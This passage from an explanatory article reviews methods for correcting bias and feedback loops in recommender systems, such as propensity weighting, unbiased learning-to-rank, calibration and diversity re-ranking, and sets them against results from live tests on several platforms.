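Clipping reduces noise but adds a permanent bias. Ten extra ratings move the clipped estimate by only 0.05, but the 50 non-fans now represent 250 people instead of 500. Here the bias outweighs the reduction in noise, but clipping makes more sense when the log is small or some propensities are tiny.

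Self-normalization has a small bias that shrinks as data accumulate, and it keeps the estimate within the range of the ratings. If all 1,000 people would rate the film 5 and 60 non-fans happened to see it, inverse propensity scoring would give an impossible 5.5, while self-normalization would give 5. Self-normalization often, but not always, reduces noise. In the table, it does worse than the basic method when ten extra non-fans see the film.

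The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right. Good predictions also reduce noise, because the weights then apply only to the small errors that remain. Despite its name, the estimate can be much worse than inverse propensity scoring when both the propensities and the predictions are wrong, as the last row shows.

### Songs and coats chosen at random

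Schnabel and colleagues first tested the correction on data where they knew every rating. They used a model to fill in 944 MovieLens users' ratings of all 1,683 films, then revealed about 5% of them. Ratings of 4 or 5 stars were the most likely to be revealed, and each star below 4 cut the chance by three quarters.

They then scored some deliberately flawed predictions. One set predicted 5 stars for a number of 1-star films, and another predicted 5 stars for the same number of 4-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. The ordinary estimate from the revealed ratings was 0.011 for the first and 0.173 for the second, which made the first set look more accurate even though its true error was about four times as large. On average, inverse propensity scoring gave the true error for both sets.

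Testing on real people requires ratings of randomly chosen items. Yahoo had about 300,000 ratings from 15,400 users for songs they chose themselves. Of these users, 5,400 also rated ten random songs. For the coat data, Schnabel and colleagues paid 290 people to shop in a simulated store with 300 coats, then rate 24 they had looked at and 16 random ones. For both datasets, the researchers trained on the self-chosen items and tested on the random ones. Weighting cut the mean squared error of a matrix factorization from 1.891 to 0.989 for songs and from 1.202 to 1.093 for coats.

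The result for songs flatters the correction somewhat. To estimate the propensities, Schnabel and colleagues used Bayes' rule:

P(logged | rating r) = P(r | logged) × P(logged) / P(r).

If 5-star ratings made up 20% of the log but 5% of a random sample, they would be four times as likely as the average rating to reach the log. Calculating this requires some random ratings, so the researchers set aside 5% of the test data, which the unweighted model was not given. If people rate random songs lower than songs they choose, this extra data could reduce the error just by lowering every prediction, without ranking the songs better.

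The propensities in the coat test came from a logistic regression on details such as a shopper's age and a coat's colour, without any random data. Its 9% improvement is therefore probably a better guide to what a platform without such data could expect.

Few platforms publish randomized logs. Yahoo's front-page experiment and Kuaishou's randomly inserted videos are exceptions.

### Correcting for position in a list

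Search engines face a version of the same problem, since people click on results near the top partly because of their position. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) assumed that a user clicks on a result if they look at its position and find it relevant, so the propensity is the chance that the user looks at that position. Their method trains a ranking to place previously clicked results near the top, weighting each click by 1 divided by its propensity, without having to interpret missing clicks.

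A small experiment is enough to estimate the propensities. For some searches, the engine swaps the top result with one further down. If a result gets clicks in 30% of searches when it is first and 6% when it is fifth, users look at the fifth position 20% as often as the first, so each click there should count five times as much. Only the ratios between propensities matter, since multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which ranking is best.

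In simulations, extra click data barely improved an uncorrected ranking method, but it brought the corrected method close to the quality of a ranking trained on complete expert judgments. With little data, the uncorrected method did better, though clipping narrowed the gap. Overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could make the corrected method no better than the uncorrected one, or even worse.

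Joachims and colleagues also tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. They trained on about 7,200 clicks collected over three weeks, then mixed results from the corrected and uncorrected rankings in the same lists. The corrected ranking's results got more clicks in 95 searches and fewer in 60, and the two tied in 102. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the test covered few searches on one specialized site.

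Results were less encouraging on a much larger log released by the Chinese search company Baidu, which covers 1.2 billion search sessions and includes expert ratings of results for about 7,000 queries. The team that published the data found that four correction methods did no better overall than ignoring the bias. But the test had serious problems. It used preset position weights instead of estimating them from Baidu's data, and all its models scored below a random ordering.

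Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, repeated the test more carefully. They removed placeholder documents, estimated position bias with several methods, which broadly agreed, and tuned each model. Correction reliably improved click predictions, but by the experts' standards it brought little or no consistent improvement in ranking.

They also trained six language models from scratch, with the following scores for their top ten results (higher is better).

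| Training method | No correction | Inverse propensity scoring | Learning position bias and relevance together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| Results compared within a page | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

Comparing results within a page improved the score more than any correction did, and the best model used no correction. Each method had only one model, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

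The two sets of results are compatible, because Joachims and colleagues evaluated rankings by users' clicks and Hager and colleagues by experts' judgments. On Baidu, a simple formula based on matching words ranked results better by the experts' standards than any model trained on clicks, so clicks and expert judgments evidently measure different things there. The experts also rated documents from the top 1,000 candidates for each query, while users had clicked only within the top ten. The Baidu study is therefore good evidence that removing position bias doesn't guarantee a ranking that experts prefer, but weaker evidence that users gain nothing from it.

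### Recovering ratings from a finished table

Position weights correct a single batch of data. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to undo many rounds of feedback using only the final table of ratings, with no record of what the system had shown. They modelled the observed ratings as

R_obs = R_true + α·R_obs·S,

where S measures the similarity between items and α is the chance that a user accepts a recommendation. The model treats α as the same for everyone. It also assumes that recommendations barely change users' average ratings or the overall size of each item's ratings, and that the system's influence is weak enough for its effects to shrink with each round.

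Under these assumptions, the loop changes only the strengths of the layers in the table's singular value decomposition. A layer with true strength σ ends up with strength σ/(1 − ασ²). With α = 1, a strength of 0.1 stays at about 0.1, 0.5 becomes 0.67, and 0.9 becomes 4.7, so the loop exaggerates the strongest layers most. To recover the true ratings, Sinha and colleagues solve for σ and rebuild the table. Lin and colleagues' remedy for popularity bias, which penalizes the largest singular value, has a similar effect.

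Sinha and colleagues used the difference between the observed and rebuilt tables to estimate the share of ratings that a recommender had affected. The scores were 0.04 to 0.05 for two sets of ratings from the joke site Jester, 0.27 for Netflix, and 0.28 to 0.38 for three MovieLens datasets. They took Jester's low scores as support for the method, arguing that the site ran no recommender. But Jester did recommend jokes, through a form of collaborative filtering, so its scores are poor evidence that the method can recognize data without a feedback loop. The score was 0.11 even for Music Lab participants who saw no download counts, compared with 0.15 for those who did, so a large part of a score can come from something other than feedback.

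The method cannot distinguish a strong pattern created by a feedback loop from one created by millions of people who really like the same films. It gives the same result for any two identical rating tables, whatever their histories, so that result depends on the assumption that a loop of this form produced the data. Sinha and colleagues call the table of true ratings "a convenient fiction".

### Using the system's own probabilities

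In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) assume that past ratings influence the next recommendations only through the latest trained model's predictions. Under this assumption, dividing by the probability of each recommendation given those predictions is enough to remove the loop's effect on the training data. Because the platform ran the system that made the recommendations, it can calculate this probability exactly instead of estimating it from users' characteristics.

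The basic version needs every recommendation to be possible at every step. A site that never recommends the same film twice doesn't meet this requirement, since a film's probability of being recommended falls to zero after the first time. For those cases, Krauth and colleagues use the person's earlier response instead. Their proof therefore assumes that a person's response to a recommendation doesn't change over time. It also assumes that recommending one item doesn't affect ratings of others in the same round.

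They compared their correction with earlier ones in a simulation of 3,000 users and 1,000 items, based on Chaney and colleagues' model. The mean squared error was 2.001 without correction, 1.990 with weights based on popularity, 1.896 with the best earlier method and 1.818 with theirs. The test was favourable because the system was only ten times as likely to show a top-100 item as any other, whereas a real list of 20 items would give most of the catalogue no chance of being shown.

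To study how the feedback loop affects homogenization, Krauth and colleagues compared an ordinary recommender with one that made personalized recommendations but learned from randomly chosen items, so it had no loop. In a simulation based on MovieLens, the loop made users' recommendations more alike, and the propensity correction reduced the overlap. In a simulation based on Chaney and colleagues' model, the loop made recommendations less alike, and the correction increased the overlap.

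This complicates Chaney and colleagues' conclusion that retraining homogenizes users. They compared recommenders to ideal lists and to recommenders trained only once, but not to one retrained on random data. Some of the overlap they found may come from the way matrix factorization compresses data or from a shortage of data, and removing the loop would not fix either problem.

### Imagining a different history

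*Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) begins with a simple example of narrowing, in which a system recommends only genres from a user's last three choices and the user always accepts. Someone who has chosen comedy, horror and comedy may then be given two more comedies. Horror is now outside the last three choices, so the system can never recommend it again. Every such user eventually gets only one genre. If users sometimes choose for themselves, any genre can come back. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the system never explores by recommending a genre outside the last three choices.

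Their remedy averages a user's predicted response to an item over different possible histories:

P(y | u, do(v)) = Σ P(y | u, v, x)·P(x | u).

Here y is user u's response when the system shows item v, and x is a possible history. The term do(v) means the system shows the item regardless of the user's history. The researchers create nine alternative histories for each real one, either by reversing the user's last reaction or by replacing the last item with a very different one. The real history gets a weight of 0.3, and the alternatives share the other 0.7. If an action film scores 0.9 given someone's real history and an average of 0.6 given the alternatives, its final score is 0.69.

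These weights are settings to tune rather than propensities, because nobody measured how likely the alternative histories were. The method is more a way to reduce how much recommendations depend on recent choices than a correction of the log.

Xu and colleagues split MovieLens and Amazon ratings into three periods and measured how much the diversity of recommendations changed between them. Their method reduced the change by an average of 7.2% across three recommenders, with similar accuracy. Ordinary inverse propensity scoring with clipping had mixed effects, though it clearly beat the new method with one recommender on MovieLens. The recommendations never influenced the next period's ratings, so the test did not include a working feedback loop.

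A second test used KuaiRec, a dataset in which every user has a recorded response to every video. Simulated users watched longer sequences with the new method than with the uncorrected recommenders. But the simulation ended a session as soon as a video shared a listed attribute with the one before it, which guaranteed varied recommendations an advantage.

Few tests include a feedback loop. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a 2025 review, screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy for bias over repeated rounds of retraining or with live users. Of these, 13 measured only performance, such as clicks or accuracy, and not whether outcomes became fairer. The review also cites simulations in which a remedy reduced bias at first but failed in the long run. A correction that works on one log may therefore fail after the system has retrained many times.

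### When tastes have already changed

Even a perfect correction recovers people's preferences only as they were when the log was made. Suppose repeated exposure to the film's trailers has turned 200 of the 500 non-fans into fans. The true average is now (700 × 5 + 300 × 1)/1,000 = 3.8. With the right propensities, inverse propensity scoring will give 3.8, but it cannot recover the original 3 or show that the recommender caused the change.

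Methods that address the feedback loop have the same limit. Sinha and colleagues treat recommendations as adding ratings to the table, not as altering the tastes behind them. Krauth and colleagues suggest extending their method with a model of preferences that vary over time. The extended method could track a shift from 3 to 3.8, but it would not show how much of the shift the recommender caused, because people's tastes also change for other reasons.

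## Ranking for diversity, calibration and serendipity

Unlike propensity weights, which change what a model learns, re-ranking leaves the model as it is and adds a second step that chooses which of the scored candidates the user sees. The model later retrains on responses to that list, so re-ranking can weaken the feedback loop, but only if users respond to the items it adds; otherwise, it just widens the range of items shown.

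### Penalizing similar items

Carbonell and Goldstein introduced maximal marginal relevance in 1998 to reorder documents and produce summaries. The rule starts with the most relevant item, then repeatedly adds the item with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × similarity to the closest item already in the list,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much variety counts.

Suppose a system scores one comedy at 0.90, a second comedy at 0.85 and a documentary at 0.60. The similarity between the two comedies is 0.9, and the documentary has a similarity of 0.1 to both. With λ = 0.3, the second comedy has an adjusted score of 0.595 − 0.27 = 0.325 and the documentary has 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39, so the documentary takes second place. With λ = 0.2, the second comedy stays in second place, with 0.50 to the documentary's 0.46.

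If the user watches the documentary, the log gains evidence that the original list could not have produced, and retraining can raise the scores of other documentaries. If the user ignores it, a model that treats a missing click as indifference will lower the documentary's score. If that score fell to 0.50, the documentary would be worth only 0.32, and the second comedy would return to the list in its place.

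The rule also compares items only within one person's list. If it adds the same popular documentary to everyone's list, each list becomes more varied while different people's lists become more alike.

### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process gives every possible set of items a probability, which is higher when the items are relevant and unlike one another. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) describes one for pass Culture, a French government app that gives young people credit to spend on books, cinema, theatre and other activities. Each item has a relevance score q and a vector that represents its description.

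For two items whose vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity s, the process uses a two-by-two matrix with q₁² and q₂² on the diagonal and q₁q₂s in the other two places. Its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two:

q₁²q₂² − (q₁q₂s)² = q₁²q₂²(1 − s²).

If the list has room for two items, the probability of showing each pair is proportional to its determinant. The determinant is 0.585 × 0.19 = 0.11 for the two comedies, 0.292 × 0.99 = 0.29 for the first comedy and the documentary, and 0.26 for the second comedy and the documentary. The system would therefore show both comedies about 17% of the time and pair the documentary with one of them the other 83%.

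The determinant measures the volume that the items' vectors span, so it is zero for two identical items. With three or more items, a determinantal point process can rule out combinations that maximal marginal relevance allows. Suppose a list already has two songs whose vectors are at right angles, and a third song's vector lies halfway between them. Its similarity to each is 0.71, so maximal marginal relevance would penalize it but might still add it. A determinantal point process would never show the three together, because their vectors lie in one plane and span no volume.

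A platform can draw sets at random with these probabilities, or it can build one set greedily by repeatedly adding whichever item raises the determinant most. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, YouTube's version is greedy, so a new user would always get the same first list. Pass Culture draws at random, which is also a form of exploration. It can calculate each item's chance of selection and could use that as a propensity. But it picks 60 items from the underlying model's top 1,000, so the rest of a catalogue of millions has no chance of selection.

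### Matching the mix of past choices

Calibration matches the mix of categories in a recommendation list to the mix in the user's history. Diversity rules don't aim for this match. If the only films were romance and action, the most diverse list would be half of each, whatever the user likes.

Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, explains why an accurate system can fail to recommend genres in proportion to a user's history. Suppose someone has played 70 romance films and 30 action films, and the system knows nothing about individual films. Always guessing romance will be right 70% of the time, while guessing in proportion to the history will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

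Accounting for popularity may not bring any action films into the list. In the MovieLens data that Steck used, the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. Say a person chooses romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time, and the top film in each genre accounts for 10% of that genre's plays. The top action film then has a 0.3 × 10% = 3% chance of being the person's next film, while the tenth romance film has a 0.7 × 10%/2.1 = 3.3% chance. The most accurate list of ten therefore contains only romance films.

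Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

C = Σ p(g) ln(p(g)/q̃(g)),

where p(g) is genre g's share of the history. The list's own share is q(g), and q̃(g) = 0.99q(g) + 0.01p(g), a small adjustment that avoids division by zero when a genre is missing. For the person with the 70/30 history, the values are as follows.

| Romance and action films in the list | Divergence |
|---|---|
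| 10 and 0 | 1.13 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.15 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.03 |
| 7 and 3 | 0 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.02 |

The first action film makes by far the largest difference, because the measure penalizes leaving out a genre much more than getting its share slightly wrong. The re-ranking step then looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × (sum of the films' scores) − λC,

adding one film at a time. If the scores are the probabilities above, replacing the tenth romance film with the best action film lowers the sum by 0.003 and the divergence by 0.98, so even a small λ is enough to make the swap.

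Steck tested the method on about 10 million MovieLens ratings of four stars or more, which he treated as plays. Recall is the share of hidden plays that the list contained.

| λ | Recall, list of 10 | Divergence, list of 10 | Recall, list of 50 | Divergence, list of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.9 | 0.146 | 0.084 | 0.460 | 0.061 |
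| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

In the longer list, λ = 0.9 removed two thirds of the divergence and about 1% of the recall. In the shorter list, which has less room, the same setting removed 30% of the recall. Without calibration, minor interests could vanish completely. Among the tenth of users with the worst-calibrated lists, documentaries made up about 3% of past plays but almost none of the 50 recommendations.

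### When the history is already narrow

Suppose the person likes romance and action equally, and has a 70/30 history only because earlier lists contained seven romance films for every three action films. Calibration will keep producing 70/30 lists, and new plays in the same proportion will seem to confirm them. In De Pasquale and colleagues' terms, the system has a gain of 1, so it preserves whatever mix it starts with. This is still better than showing the most accurate list, which is all romance and would raise romance to 85% of the history after 100 more plays.

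Steck recognizes that matching past interests can keep people in a filter bubble, and recommends changing the target to

βp₀(g) + (1 − β)p(g),

where p₀ gives every genre some weight. With five genres, equal weights and β = 0.1, the target for this person becomes 65% romance, 29% action and 2% for each of the other three.

This can slowly undo the narrowing. If there were only the two genres, β = 0.2 would lower the first target from 70% to 66% romance. If the person kept choosing in proportion to what they saw, their history would move towards that target, the next target would be lower still, and both would approach 50%. Someone who preferred romance would counteract this by choosing more of it than the list contained. But a person who accepted anything would end up with the platform's chosen mix, whatever their original taste.

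A platform could also calibrate to plays per display instead of raw plays. For the person who likes both genres equally, this would give a 50/50 target immediately, provided the platform had shown them enough action films to measure their interest.

### Relevant and unexpected

A serendipitous recommendation is both relevant and unexpected. Another thriller is too predictable to be serendipitous for a thriller fan, and a random opera, though unexpected, is probably irrelevant. If someone enjoys six of ten recommendations, and five of the ten come from topics new to them, between one and five could be both enjoyable and new. A serendipity measure has to count this overlap directly, because it can't be calculated from separate scores for relevance and novelty.

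The serendipity score in Chen, Wang and colleagues' exploration study does count it, for topics new to the user. Pass Culture scores only novelty. A recommendation earns 2.5 points for a new category, 2 for a new type of venue, 1 for a new subcategory, and 0.5 each for a new venue and a new genre, for a maximum of 6.5.

Both measures define "new" by the platform's own log. A regular theatregoer who has never booked a play through the app would count as discovering theatre. The log also can't show whether someone was pleasantly surprised or had been planning to see that play for weeks. Asking people would be more direct but is hard to do at scale.

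### Tests with real users

In *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (2018), Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues report that re-ranking videos on YouTube with a determinantal point process substantially increased short- and long-term engagement. This approach replaced simpler rules of thumb for breaking up runs of very similar videos.

The same family of methods lowered engagement on pass Culture. In a ten-day test, Ibrahim and colleagues split about 400,000 users among the original recommender, a process based on relevance and variety, and one based on variety alone.

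| Version | Click rate | Average novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| Relevance and variety | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| Variety only | 0.29% | 3.59 |

The second version raised novelty by 12% but lowered clicks by 37%. If the items people clicked on were as novel as the rest of their lists, the total novelty of what they clicked on fell by about 29%. People saw a wider range of activities, but the log probably gained fewer clicks on unfamiliar ones than before. Dropping relevance altogether lowered clicks by another 14% and raised novelty by only another 2%.

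The two platforms' results are compatible. Removing the fifth near-identical video from a feed does very little harm, whereas drawing 60 items from a pool of 1,000 brings in many that suit the user much less. Pass Culture's method had lowered predicted relevance by 24% before the live test.

People may also respond differently to novel content depending on its source. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 2.1 million WeChat users in which peers exposed people to more novel content, while algorithms brought more engagement with it.

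Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, tested calibration on the film service of the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2. Their method sorts films into popular, middling and niche, then matches the mix in the recommendation list to the mix in the user's history. Popularity bias begins with shrinkage and compression in the model, but the method addresses it by adjusting the list and leaves the model unchanged.

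The usual settings had little effect. When the researchers counted the top 20% of films as popular, most users' histories looked mainstream, and fewer than 30% of the test group got a different list. The substitutions also came near the end of a ten-film row, where few people scrolled. The researchers therefore re-ranked only the first five films and lowered the threshold for popularity. They ran three versions between December 2022 and March 2023. Each cell in the table gives the control group first and the re-ranked group second.

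| Version | Click rate | Different films shown | Different films watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% count as popular | 24.87%, 25.18% | 3,038, 2,682 | 2,545, 2,884 |
| Top 2.5% count as popular | 18.91%, 18.12% | 2,860, 2,242 | 2,540, 2,954 |
| Niche films inserted at random | 22.59%, 23.10% | 2,625, 2,542 | 2,492, 2,960 |

Clicks rose by 1.25% with the first version, fell by 4.18% with the second and rose by 2.25% with the third. Klimashevskaia and colleagues used one-sided tests, although the changes went in both directions. With two-sided tests, only the third change would be statistically significant. The best-supported gain therefore came from films that the system had not matched to the user. This suggests that people clicked out of curiosity, which might fade in a longer test.

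Re-ranking also reduced the number of different films that people saw in the recommendations by as much as 22%. The researchers suggest that this was because the control group scrolled further to find something to watch. The number of films watched rose by 13% to 19% with re-ranking, but the re-ranked group watched more films than the recommendations showed them. They must have found some of those films elsewhere on the service, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the new lists.

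### Does the effect survive retraining?

Few studies test re-ranking inside a feedback loop. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* covers 24 studies, of which 17 changed the model or its training and only three changed the output list. One of the three is the TV 2 test, which measured clicks but not how the model changed. The other two are simulations of music recommenders.

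In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) simulated 50 rounds of retraining with films, music and products. In each round, every user picked one item uniformly at random from a list of 30 and rated it, with ratings averaging 4 out of 5. The researchers compared several ordinary recommenders with versions re-ranked to promote less popular items. The two re-ranking methods were calibration by popularity and xQuAD, which promotes items outside the bestsellers that account for 80% of interactions.

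With the larger MovieLens dataset, both methods kept popularity bias lower throughout, but only when re-ranking had a weight of 0.6 or 0.8 out of 1. The effects were often weak with Epinions, a sparser set of product data, possibly because the loop had more influence there. By the end, simulated choices made up about 59% of the Epinions data, compared with 34% of the MovieLens data.

The simulation re-ranked the lists in every round, so it shows that continued re-ranking can keep working, but not that a temporary intervention has lasting effects. The choice rule also favoured re-ranking, because simulated users accepted a niche item as readily as a popular one, and as readily in 30th place as in first. At TV 2, people often didn't scroll to the substituted films, and pass Culture users clicked much less on the more varied lists.

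The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues is better evidence on temporary changes, since late-night use was still higher eight weeks after the boost ended. But the boost promoted particular videos rather than variety, and how much of the lasting effect came from the algorithm is uncertain. A direct test would re-rank one group's lists for variety for a few weeks, train a separate model on that group's responses, then stop re-ranking and check whether the model's own lists stayed broader.

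### Does diversity cost accuracy?

If accuracy means the sum of the model's scores, re-ranking cannot improve it, because the original list already contains the items with the highest scores. Steck found a similar result on held-out data, where recall fell. The dispute is over whether these measures reflect what users gain from a list.

One objection is that they count every hit separately, even though a person choosing a film for the evening needs only one. Suppose someone wants romance on 70% of evenings and action on the other 30%, and any film of the right genre has a 50% chance of appealing to them.

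| List of four | Average number of appealing films | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 romance | 1.4 | 66% |
| 3 romance, 1 action | 1.2 | 76% |
| 2 romance, 2 action | 1.0 | 75% |

Mixed lists are less accurate when measured by the average number of hits, but they give the person a better chance of finding something to watch. Some ranking measures account for this by modelling a user who goes down the list and stops at the first suitable item.

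The log is another source of error. Ordinary offline tests favour the system that collected the data, so they tend to exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by re-ranking, because re-ranking brings in more films that the user never saw.

Live tests sometimes find no conflict between engagement and diversity. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, compared five ways of choosing videos for 109,318 users of the German public broadcaster ARD over two weeks.

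| Method | Average share of a video played | Share of catalogue recommended | Variety within lists | Recommendations from the top 2% of videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN (neighbourhood) | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |
| ALS (matrix factorization) | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Mult-DAE (neural network) | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Random | 36.8% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |

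Among the personalized methods, ItemKNN engaged people most, covered the most of the catalogue and relied least on popular videos. Its lists were also the least varied, though only by a small margin. The usual trade-off between engagement and diversity therefore appeared within each person's list but not across the catalogue. The neural network had scored highest in the offline test, so choosing on offline accuracy alone would have lowered engagement and favoured popular videos more.

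At Netflix, too, the improvements that Aridor and colleagues studied made viewing less concentrated while engagement rose. The effects held steady or grew over the 60 days.

But both are comparisons between models, and a better model can find less popular items that suit a user. They don't show what happens when a platform keeps the same model and forces more variety into its lists. Pass Culture did that and lost clicks from real users, so the trade-off isn't just a product of offline measurement. The size of the loss depends on how strongly the platform pushes for variety, and a small push may cause none.

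### Who sets the amount

No formula determines how much diversity a person should get, so someone has to choose λ, β and the categories. The categories matter as much as the weights. *A comparison of calibrated and intent-aware recommendations* (2019) tested two ways of defining a user's interests, by item features and by dividing the user's history into smaller profiles. The second gave the highest precision and the best balance of relevance and diversity on two datasets.

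The platforms in these tests chose measures that suited their own aims. TV 2 wanted more engagement and more exposure for its catalogue, and judged the results mainly by clicks. A commercial service may also value diversity because it is associated with retention, as Anderson and colleagues found at Spotify. ARD has a legal duty to serve the public, so it tracks coverage, variety and popularity as measures of public value. Pass Culture exists partly to broaden young people's cultural habits, and reports its novelty score to the French Ministry of Culture. That score reflects a judgment about which discoveries matter. A manga reader who books a first trip to the theatre can earn the maximum 6.5 points, while one who tries a new genre of book from the usual shop earns 0.5.

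A public programme has a stronger case than a shop for nudging people towards theatre, because broadening people's habits is one of its aims. But recommendations that people ignore don't broaden their habits, so the display score is a poor measure of the programme's success.

Calibration gives users less control than it seems to, because it takes its target from their histories, which partly reflect what the platform showed them. Letting people choose their recommender would give them more direct control. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a simulation in which users could switch between a general recommender and one devoted to a single niche genre, and both the people with niche tastes and the providers of niche items benefited. This arrangement works best for people who already know what they are missing, since someone who has never seen a documentary on the service has little reason to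 ask for more of them.
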